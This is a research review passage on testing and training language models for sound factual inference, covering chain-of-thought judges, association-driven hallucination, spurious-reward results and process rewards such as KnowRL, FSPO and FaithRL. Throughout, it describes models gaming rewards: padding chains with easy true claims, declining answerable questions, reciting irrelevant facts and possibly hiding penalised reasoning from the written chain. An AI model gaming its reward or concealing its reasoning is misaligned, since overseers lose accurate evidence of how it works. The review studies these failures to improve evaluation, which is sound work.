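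In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) provide the most direct test of Wen and colleagues' judge. They took 720 correct solutions by recent small models and damaged them in controlled ways. The judge approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with one wrong number in the middle of the chain. With f at 92% and r at 10%, the denominator of the fraction above is about zero, so the judge's approval is no evidence that a solution is free of this kind of error. Two larger judges did no better. Deleting the last quarter of the chain but keeping the answer also made little difference to the approval rate.

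The larger judges based their verdicts on the final answer. They rejected far more solutions when it was wrong, but the increase was smaller if the same wrong number also appeared throughout the chain. Wen and colleagues' judge approved most of the wrong answers too.

A single altered number that later steps ignore is much like a typing mistake, and a human marker might not penalize it. The test therefore doesn't show that the judge would miss a more basic error, such as treating a rhombus as a square. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that judging the chains lowered pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models, so judges do reject many of the older models' solutions. For current models the difference was only 4.1 points. We can't tell from CoT-Pass@K whether the newer chains are nearly all sound or have flaws too subtle for the judge.

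Yeadon and colleagues found the same reliance on answers in stronger judges. When they told eight models the right answer to each physics question, the models became much better at spotting errors in solutions with wrong answers. The models showed no sign of improving on solutions with right answers and flawed steps, which are the ones CoT-Pass@K needs a judge to catch. In another test, they told the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, and the share of flawed solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they gave the judges a sound solution and told them that a different, wrong answer was correct, the share of sound solutions flagged rose by 58 points. In most of the newly flagged solutions, the judge blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

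Even judges that read the steps have difficulty with longer and harder arguments. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs that a language model had accepted. Factual chains are usually much shorter, and any judge should be able to check the step from "Stoker was born in Dublin" to "Stoker was born in Ireland". But a factual question has few plausible answers, so bad reasoning reaches the right one more often. If a model answers the *Dracula* question 100 times and gets "Ireland" 30 times, always by bad reasoning, a judge with Gemini's error rate has a 60% chance of approving at least one of those 30 chains. It therefore makes more sense to report the share of right answers with approved chains, corrected for the judge's errors, than to give a model credit for a single approved chain in 100 attempts.

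### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

Some mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on a judge. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether its conclusion is famous. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports on a computer-checked proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

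Formal checking avoids a failure that *QEDBENCH* (2026) found in language-model judges. Some models invented a proof when asked to prove a false statement, and the judges rewarded them, while models that pointed out the mistake lost marks. A proof checker would reject the invented proof, but it can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Wang and colleagues note that translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements is still a significant challenge.

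For claims about the world, the main obstacle is checking the premises, not translating the steps. The *Dracula* chain is easy to write in a formal language: Stoker wrote the book, Stoker was born in Dublin, Dublin is in Ireland, so the author was born in Ireland. A checker would accept this chain, but it would also accept the version that credits the book to Le Fanu, because the conclusion follows just as well from that premise. Logic alone can't establish who wrote *Dracula*, so the checker would need that fact from another source to reject the false version.

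## Testing for inference from association

A model that answers from association relies on things that tend to appear together in text, such as a title and a country, a surname and a nationality, or a benchmark question and its published answer. To detect this, an evaluator needs questions where association and inference give different answers, or questions that keep the association but remove the fact that supports the answer.

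### How association produces an answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, give an example from SimpleQA. The question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. To measure how strongly two names are associated, they counted Wikipedia articles:

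J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

J was 0.0785 between "computer scientist" and the wrong society, and 0.0099 between "computer scientist" and the right one. Adve's profession was therefore about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer.

The form of a question can also suggest an answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that a model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The word "Paris" alone might explain that, so Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact, and then asked about the same facts using another type's pattern. The accuracy of the largest model (13 billion parameters) fell from 94% to 40%. In the usual pattern, replacing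 key words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy (93%), but using random words lowered it to 13%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough to produce the answer.

### An experiment with planted correlations

It is hard to know which associations a model has learned from ordinary training text. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, such as birth city and employer. They linked each surname to particular attributes and controlled the strength of the link with a probability ρ. A person got the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise got one drawn at random from all possible values.

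They trained small models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of them. To test the models, they changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training set. The new people kept their familiar surnames, which preserved the association. Because these people had never appeared in training, any birthplace a model gave for them was a hallucination.

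The researchers then tried to tell these hallucinations from true answers. Some of their detectors used the probabilities the model gave to its words, and one probed the model's internal state. Several worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same thing happened when they added the invented people to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

A model's confidence stops being a useful test when ρ is high. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. At ρ = 0, a model that has learned nothing about a person can only give each city a probability of about 1%, and this uncertainty is easy to detect. At ρ = 0.9, the city linked to the person's surname has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 90.1%. That confidence is justified, given what the model learned, but it doesn't show that the model has stored anything about the person. For the same reason, getting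 the same answer to a question ten times doesn't establish inference.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified type of statistical model. A model of this type that generalises well must learn the strong correlations, and it will then make confident predictions about cases it has never seen. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check for hallucinations but nearly useless on new cases.

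Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people didn't solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Larger models did no better, but the models ranged only from 100 million to 1 billion parameters and none was trained with reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to current reasoning models.

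Some evidence comes from larger models. Wang and colleagues put SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two other models and sorted the answers by J. The models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often when the question and answer were more strongly associated. The researchers could run the full set of detectors on only two of the models, and most of those detectors did little better than chance on the most strongly associated answers. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because strongly associated names may differ from others in many ways, including how much has been written about them.

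### Shortcuts in multi-hop questions

Questions that require several facts should be harder to answer by association, but some still allow it. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) examined questions that come with documents, looking for those a model could answer by matching words in the question to a single sentence. This was possible for 151 of 715 questions with a bridge entity (21%) in a small version of HotpotQA, but for only 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. A high score on this HotpotQA set is therefore weaker evidence of inference.

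In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) compared the steps in models' answers with the steps each question required. They gave six reasoning models questions with documents and counted a hop each time a model took information from a different document. People then sorted 1,080 responses into seven classes. The table illustrates the classes with invented examples for the *Dracula* question, which requires a hop from the novel to Stoker and another from Stoker to Ireland.

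| Class | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Goes from *Dracula* to Stoker, then to Ireland |
| Right number of hops, some wrong | Goes from *Dracula* to Le Fanu, then to Ireland |
| Too few hops, all correct | Finds Stoker, then answers without looking up his birthplace |
| Too few hops, some wrong | Reads where the novel begins and answers "Romania" |
| Irrelevant hops after the required ones | Reaches Ireland, then reads about Stoker's theatre |
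| Irrelevant hops before or among the required ones | Reads about Vlad the Impaler before finding Stoker |
| Misread question | Looks for the birthplace of Count Dracula |

Almost all right answers came from responses in which every hop was correct and none was missing or unnecessary. This is fairly encouraging, since widespread guessing from association would have produced many right answers with missing or wrong hops. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, a set designed to prevent shortcuts. Its accuracy there was very high, but far fewer of its responses were fully correct. Some of that gap may be harmless, because a response with all the right hops and one irrelevant one doesn't count as fully correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes skipped a hop on questions comparing two things and still answered correctly, which Yadav and colleagues consider a possible shortcut.

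This method classifies only what a model writes, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. Four of the six models were also distilled, and the study didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning.

Some questions may not have a supported path. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had a language model extract simple facts from the passages supplied with three sets of multi-hop questions, then searched for a chain of facts leading to each answer. They found no such chain for about 3% of HotpotQA questions and up to 14% of MuSiQue questions. If the search was accurate, a model that answers these questions correctly must be using outside knowledge or a shortcut. The search probably missed some valid chains, so these percentages don't measure how often models use shortcuts. For evidence of shortcut use, Kwon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ishii and colleagues, which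 found that models reached a non-trivial share of their correct answers to multi-hop questions without a fully supported path.

### The random-reward puzzle

Mathematics provides surprising evidence about remembered answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Accurate rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The random rewards therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from accurate rewards, even though they contained no information about which answers were right.

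The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

#### Clipping

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can move a token's probability, often to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. The upper limit is 0.6 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.85, which it can never reach. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel out, but clipping limits increases for less likely tokens more than for likely ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes writing code as part of its reasoning, which may help with mathematics.

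Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculated that the effect of clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. When they turned clipping off, random rewards often still improved the model, and leaving clipping on sometimes made the model worse.

#### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers appeared in a model's training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and having them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with Llama's 2.4%.

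In one example, a related Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks for how many n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Nobody could infer the rest of the question or its answer from those opening words. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

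To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems requiring five or ten steps. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. This supports the view that random rewards mainly helped Qwen recall memorized answers to MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that such training makes the model recall answers instead of reasoning.

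#### An underestimated starting point

Some of the gain may come from learning the prompt format rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model did much worse when given the problems in the standard chat format, which it hadn't been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it could already get without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

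#### Abilities the model already has

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation because the gains depend on how strong the model is. A distilled Llama model improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model that may have been contaminated did not. However, they say that the distilled model's base and teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't rule contamination out.

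Their mathematical explanation is also incomplete. If n of G responses are right, replacing accurate rewards with random ones costs the right responses, on average,

n(G − n) / G

in reward relative to the group average. With 8 right responses out of 16, the loss is 4, but with 14 it is only 1.75, so random rewards disturb a strong model less. But this is also the entire amount that accurate rewards would have given those responses. What remains is zero on average, which explains why a strong model might not get worse but not why it would improve.

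In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for something besides contamination. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. In one experiment, they trained two versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average, and the later one, which had begun training on more specialised text, gained 4.5.

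In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. The best of 32 training runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. They conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even if the reward is unrelated to which answers are right. The averages show the effect of random rewards better than the best runs do, because identifying the best run requires knowing the right answers.

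Contamination can explain much of the MATH-500 results but not the gains on new problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. They recommend training a second copy of the model with random rewards as a baseline. If both copies improve by the same amount, the gain is not evidence that rewarding right answers taught the model anything.

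### Questions where association and fact disagree

Contamination is harder to define for factual questions, because the model is supposed to have learned facts from its training text. To answer the *Dracula* question from memory, the model must have read that Stoker came from Dublin, but if it has read the question with its answer, it doesn't need to make the inference.

The most direct test uses two sets of questions. The strongest association gives the right answer in one set, as with *Things Fall Apart*, and a wrong answer in the other, as with *Dracula*. An evaluator can find the strongest association by counting how often names occur together, or by asking the model for an immediate answer, as in the earlier test for remembered answers. The model answers both sets before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows an invented result for two sets of equal size.

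| Association and fact | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Disagree | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Average | 50% | 58.5% | 8.5 points |

The average gain looks respectable, but nearly all of it comes from the questions where association gives the right answer. To estimate how much is due to inference, suppose the model answers a share i of the questions by inference and a share a by association, and gets the rest wrong. If these shares are the same in both sets, then

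accuracy where they agree = i + a

accuracy where they disagree = i

Inference therefore rose from 30% to 32%, and association from 40% to 53%. Association gives the right answer on only half of the questions, so its 13-point rise contributed 6.5 points of the average gain, or about three quarters, and inference contributed the other 2.

If this explanation is right, wrong answers like "Romania" should have risen from 40% to 53% of all answers in the second set. If they didn't, something else must have caused the difference, such as better recall of the facts needed for the first set.

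With 500 questions in each set, a 2-point rise could easily be due to chance, but a 13-point difference between the two gains probably isn't.

Matching the sets is the hardest part, because books set in their author's own country may also have better-known authors. One solution is to compare books by the same author. Stoker's *The Snake's Pass* is set in Ireland, so association gives the right answer for that book and the wrong one for *Dracula*, although both answers depend on where Stoker was born. But *The Snake's Pass* is much more obscure, so the evaluator should also check that the model knows who wrote it.

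### Changing or removing the link

Evaluators could also change the fact that connects the question to the answer. For example, they could tell the model to suppose a Norwegian wrote *Dracula*, then ask for the author's country again. A model that uses the connecting fact should answer "Norway", while one that relies on the title would still say "Romania". This tests whether a model can follow a fact in the prompt, which may be easier than using one from memory.

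The evaluator could also remove the fact, as Wang and colleagues did by changing middle names. For example, the evaluator could invent a novel set in Transylvania and ask which country its author comes from. The question has no true answer, so the model should answer that it has no information about the book. If it confidently answers "Romania", it is relying on the setting. Comparing how often this happens before and after training would show whether reinforcement learning has made it more common.

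Evaluators can also look for facts that the model has never seen together. In their study of shortcuts in two-hop questions, Yang and colleagues describe a case in which OLMo 7B correctly combined two facts even though the subject and the answer never appeared together in its training text. The model therefore couldn't have learned a direct association between the subject and the answer from any one passage. This check requires access to the training text, which most developers don't publish.

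### New facts and partial questions

A model can't have memorized the answers to questions about events after its training data ends. But it can't know the new facts either, so the evaluator has to supply at least one of them. For example, the prompt could name the author of a new novel and leave the model to recall where that author was born. This tests whether the model combines the facts, but not whether it would have recalled both. The model could also still rely on association, since the author's surname may suggest a nationality.

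Wu and colleagues' partial-text test can identify memorized questions, but it works best when the wording is long and unusual. A model that completes "In which country was the author of" with "*Dracula* born?" may have guessed a famous book. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME when given the first 80% of the text, even though the exam was newer than the model. The last few words of a problem are sometimes easy to guess, so an evaluator needs a set of new questions for comparison. A model that fails to complete a question may still have been trained on a differently worded version.

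### Testing before and after reinforcement learning

A brief search found no study that gives one model factual questions where association and fact agree or disagree and compares its answers before and after reinforcement learning. The closest match is *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which planted a cue in the training prompts that usually appeared with tasks requiring a search tool. When the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, models learned to search whenever they saw it, even on mathematics problems that didn't need a search. At 70% or below, they mostly didn't learn to do this.

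Assuming the same threshold for factual questions would be risky, because the model in the arithmetic experiment described earlier learned to follow hints that were right only 75% of the time.

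## Rewarding true and supported steps

An outcome reward gives the answer "Ireland" the same score whether the model inferred it soundly or guessed it. A process reward might distinguish the two, because it also scores what the model writes before its answer. Developers can reward true claims in the chain of thought or steps that match supplied documents. They can also score only the answer, rewarding true claims or abstention when the model is unsure. Many methods combine several of these rewards.

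| What earns the reward | What the developer needs | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| True claims in the chain | A source to check every claim against | Write only safe, easy claims |
| Steps backed by documents | The passages that settle each question | Restate the passages without using them |
| True claims in the answer | A source, and a way to judge relevance | Answer briefly, or give true facts about something else |
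| Abstention when unsure | A penalty for wrong answers, set in advance | Decline questions it could have answered |

Checking claims is slow. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained on about 4,000 questions with four responses to each. Their checker at first took about two minutes per response, so checking all 16,000 responses one after another would have taken about 22 days. They cut the time per response to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, but the checker then used 32 GPUs, as many as the training itself.

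### When abstaining is worth more than guessing

Rewarding abstention is much cheaper, because it requires only the final answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the usual outcome reward, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 the threshold is 90%. In the earlier *Dracula* example, where 4 of 16 responses were right, abstaining is better once λ is above 1/3.

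The rule works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It also can't distinguish inference from association. In the experiment with invented people, a model could be 90.1% confident of a birth city from a surname alone, and a penalty would discourage that guess only if λ were above about 9.1. But if the penalty is too large, the model may abstain in every response to a question. That question then provides no training signal for GRPO, which can't train the model to try answering again.

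### KnowRL: a reward for true claims and for abstaining

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combined a reward for abstaining with a reward for true claims in the chain. For each response:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The share of supported claims is the fact reward, from 0 to 1. A chain with no claims gets 0.
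2. GPT-4o-mini also grades the final answer. A right answer earns 2, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer costs 1.
3. The response gains 1 if it has the required format and loses 1 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO uses the sum of the three scores as the response's reward.

Subtracting 1 from each answer score gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −2 for a wrong answer. GRPO uses only score differences within a group, so this is the rule above with λ = 2, and the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure. A refusal that makes no claims earns no fact reward, so if half the claims in an answering chain are true, the threshold drops to 50%. A model can still earn the fact reward when it refuses by first stating some easy facts.

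The fact reward is also small compared with the answer reward. A chain that goes correctly from Stoker to Dublin to Ireland gets a reward of 4, while one that credits *Dracula* to Le Fanu but supports its other two claims gets 3.67. KnowRL gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training will usually still reinforce the claim about Le Fanu, though slightly less than the correct chain.

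Ren and colleagues tested several versions of the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows what happened on 300 SimpleQA questions.

| Reward | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and true claims | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
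| All three, but a refusal costs 1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

KnowRL cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but the number of right answers stayed at five out of 300. The entire improvement came from declining to answer more questions, and most of it appeared without the fact reward. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the fact reward raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

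The model also still answered far too many questions. It was right on less than 3% of those it attempted, so a well-calibrated model would have declined nearly all of them. This small model stored few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, and a larger model might make better use of the reward. Ren and colleagues found a similar drop in wrong answers, from 83.0% to 68.3%, in a 14-billion-parameter version.

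The last row of the table fits the abstention rule. If a refusal and a wrong answer both carry a penalty of 1, the answer reward gives the model no reason to refuse. Refusals still rose early in training before falling back. Ren and colleagues attribute the rise to the penalty for wrong answers, but that can't be the full explanation, because refusals carried the same penalty.

KnowRL had little clear effect on reasoning tests. In a single run, the model's GPQA-Diamond score fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, while its 2025 AIME score rose from 30.0% to 33.3%, a difference of one problem. Averaged over five attempts per question, both scores rose slightly, from 45.5% to 47.0% on GPQA-Diamond and from 29.3% to 34.0% on AIME. So teaching the model to abstain apparently didn't damage its mathematics, a risk with this kind of training.

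Ren and colleagues also report that the claims in the chains became steadily more accurate during training. But the chains became much shorter as the model learned to refuse briefly, so part of the gain may come from the model making fewer risky claims.

### FSPO: scoring each sentence

Li and Ng designed FSPO, a method that can penalise a false sentence even when the response as a whole does well. It requires questions that come with relevant documents.

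1. A checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the chain with the documents. A sentence scores +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" therefore score 0.
2. The response's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is right.
3. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual.
4. In a response with a positive advantage, FSPO reverses the sign for any contradicted sentence. In a response with a negative advantage, it reverses the sign for any supported sentence.

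Suppose a model writes four responses to the *Dracula* question, two of which are the same, and the documents are encyclopedia articles on the novel and on Stoker.

| Chain | Sentence scores | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoker wrote it; he was born in Dublin; Dublin is in Ireland | +1, +1, +1 | 2 | +1.59 |
| Le Fanu wrote it; he was born in Dublin; Dublin is in Ireland | −1, 0, +1 | 1 | +0.12 |
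| It opens in Transylvania; Transylvania is in Romania; so the author was born in Romania (two responses) | +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 | −0.86 |

FSPO comes much closer to rewarding factual inference than an outcome reward alone. In the Le Fanu example, an outcome reward alone would give every token in the response an advantage of +1. FSPO gives the response as a whole an advantage of only +0.12, and the false sentence −0.12.

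Li and Ng trained with this reward on 2,000 multi-hop questions and with an ordinary outcome reward on 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HaluEval | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 | 35.7% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 13.3% |

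These are large gains, but ordinary GRPO on the same questions would have produced some of them. The HaluEval score also started below chance, so part of its rise may come only from better formatting.

Li and Ng's comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative. FSPO stayed ahead on both MATH-500 and HaluEval throughout training, and its chains had higher factuality scores at about the same length. It also did better than a version that added the average sentence score to the reward without reversing any signs. Which parts of a chain are rewarded therefore seems to matter, as well as the size of the reward. Training on more than 2,000 factual questions didn't improve HaluEval scores further, and with 8,000 the mathematics scores fell.

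### True sentences that don't help

The *Dracula* example also shows a weakness in FSPO. The two responses that end in "Romania" have an advantage of −0.86, but their sentences about Transylvania are true and the documents support them. FSPO reverses the sign for those sentences, so they get +0.86. Training then makes the model more likely to mention Transylvania, although doing so led it to the wrong country.

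*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both KnowRL and FSPO on the grounds that a model rewarded for any true sentence can fill its chain with true statements that are irrelevant to the question. FaithRL instead checks each step against the evidence needed to answer the question, which multi-hop question sets usually list. For *Dracula*, the list would say that Stoker wrote it and that he was born in Dublin, Ireland. A step passes if all the knowledge it uses is on this list.

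Gui and colleagues then multiply each step's advantage by a weight, which is either 1 or a smaller number α:

| Response's advantage | Step passes | Step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | α |
| Zero or negative | α | 1 |

The sentences about Transylvania now get the full penalty in a failed response and only a fraction of the credit in a successful one. If a response correctly names Stoker and then goes wrong, the correct part gets a smaller penalty.

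The final answer has its own reward, based on the model's results before training. If the original model was right on a share x₀ of the questions and wrong on a share y₀, a right answer earns y₀, a needless refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs x₀. Dividing everything by y₀ gives the abstention rule with λ = x₀/y₀, so the threshold for answering is

x₀/(x₀ + y₀)

The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the share of attempted questions that the original model got right. If the original model got 40% of all questions right and 40% wrong, the threshold is 50%. If it got 60% right and 20% wrong, the threshold is 75%. A weak model therefore has more reason to attempt an answer than a strong one. The model also earns y₀ for refusing a question that its documents can't answer.

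Across three sets of multi-hop questions, Gui and colleagues report a hallucination rate 4.7 points lower than with earlier reinforcement learning methods, and 1.6 points more correct responses. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training and by 6.5% on other kinds. Their "truthful helpfulness score" rose by 16 points. The score equals the share of right answers minus x₀/y₀ times the share of wrong ones, so the reward trains the model on it directly, which makes the gain less impressive.

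This remedy is hard to apply to most real questions because they don't come with a list of the required facts, and many have several good routes to the answer. A chain that reached Ireland from a true statement about Stoker's nationality could fail the check if the list contained only his birthplace. The check also covers only the facts a step uses, not what it concludes from them. Under a literal reading of the definition, a step that uses no facts passes. Gui and colleagues' theory assumes that a chain containing all the required facts always ends in the right answer, and that a chain containing only required facts never ends in a hallucination. They found these assumptions held more than 80% of the time on standard tests.

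Models that use a search engine collect their own documents, so a developer can reward them for staying faithful to those documents. A faithful chain of thought can still be false if the search returns a page that is wrong, or irrelevant if the model chose a poor search query.

### Long answers: precision, detail and relevance

Irrelevance is an even bigger problem when the answer is several paragraphs long. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a chain and then a long factual answer. Their reward ignores the truth of the chain and scores only the answer:

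R = F/(T + 1) + a log(1 + F) + bW

Here T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. a and b set the weight of each part. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are true. A model can raise its precision by saying less. An answer with a single claim that is true has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 true claims out of 50 has a precision of 90%. The second term therefore rewards detail. The third term is there to stop the model from reciting true facts about something else, which the first two terms would still reward. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model said that he was an immigration lawyer, added that it had few details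 about his work, and then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law.

The table shows the effect of each reward term, averaged over six tests. In the last column, GPT-4o compares the answers with the original model's. The relevance weight b was 0.1 wherever the reward included relevance.

| Reward | Claims that are true | True claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
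| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest share of true claims, but GPT-4o chose those answers least often. An evaluator who looked only at the share of true claims would have picked the model trained this way. Adding a reward for relevance reduced precision somewhat but made the answers slightly better overall than the original model's.

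The case for rewarding detail is weaker. Chen and colleagues trained their main model without the detail term, and its answers still contained 23% more true claims than the original model's. This may be because the "+ 1" in the first term penalises very short answers. A single true claim scores only 0.5, while 45 true claims out of 50 score 0.88.

This training made the answers much more accurate, but it gives no direct evidence about the chains. The reward doesn't measure whether the chain's facts are true or whether the answer depends on them, so in that respect it is still an outcome reward, though it measures the outcome much better.

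### Gains under a different checker

A model trained against a checker may learn to satisfy that checker without becoming more truthful. The simplest precaution is to evaluate the model with a checker that was not used in training.

During training, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check the claims and the small Llama model to judge relevance. For the final tests, they used different models to check the claims and GPT-4o to compare the answers, and the gains held. However, the claim checkers used in training and testing both split the answer into claims and look for support with Google Search, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, which they estimate would cost about $4 per response.

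Another team reran FSPO and got a less encouraging result. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions from supplied passages. HHEM-2.1 scored the sentences during training, and a separate language model later judged whether the final answers were faithful to the passages. The table also includes Nie and colleagues' own method, which is also called FaithRL but differs from Gui and colleagues' method.

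| Training | Faithful answers | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

FSPO made the answers more accurate than ordinary GRPO did, but less faithful. This is some evidence that its advantage in factuality depends on the checker or the model. It isn't conclusive, because the judge assessed the answers, while FSPO rewards the chains of thought. Nie and colleagues also describe FSPO as averaging the sentence scores without penalising individual sentences. This omits the reversal of signs, so their rerun may not have tested the complete method. Ordinary GRPO also made accuracy worse, which is odd because it is supposed to reward right answers.

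Their own method also tests whether an unsupported sentence matters. When HHEM-2.1 finds one, the model rewrites the response from that sentence onward. Suppose the chain correctly says that Stoker wrote *Dracula*, then claims without support that he was born in Cardiff. If the original response earns R and the new one earns R′, the shared beginning in effect gets the average of the two. Relative to that average, the new ending gets (R′ − R)/2 and the old ending gets (R − R′)/2. With R = 0 and R′ = 1, the sentence about Cardiff and everything after it get −0.5.

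This comparison comes closer to testing dependence than a fact check does, because the two responses differ only after the suspect sentence. It is still noisy, since the model writes only one new ending, which may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to that sentence.

Nie and colleagues also examined whether false steps behind right answers do any harm. They took unsupported statements from such chains and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 59% of these unfaithfully. That figure overstates the typical risk, since the researchers had five questions written for each case and kept the one the model got wrong most often. But the result suggests that some of these statements reflect misreadings of the passage rather than just careless wording.

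### When training changes only the text

Even a perfect fact checker can judge only what the model writes. If training penalises part of the chain of thought, the model can change how it reaches the answer or leave that part out of the text.

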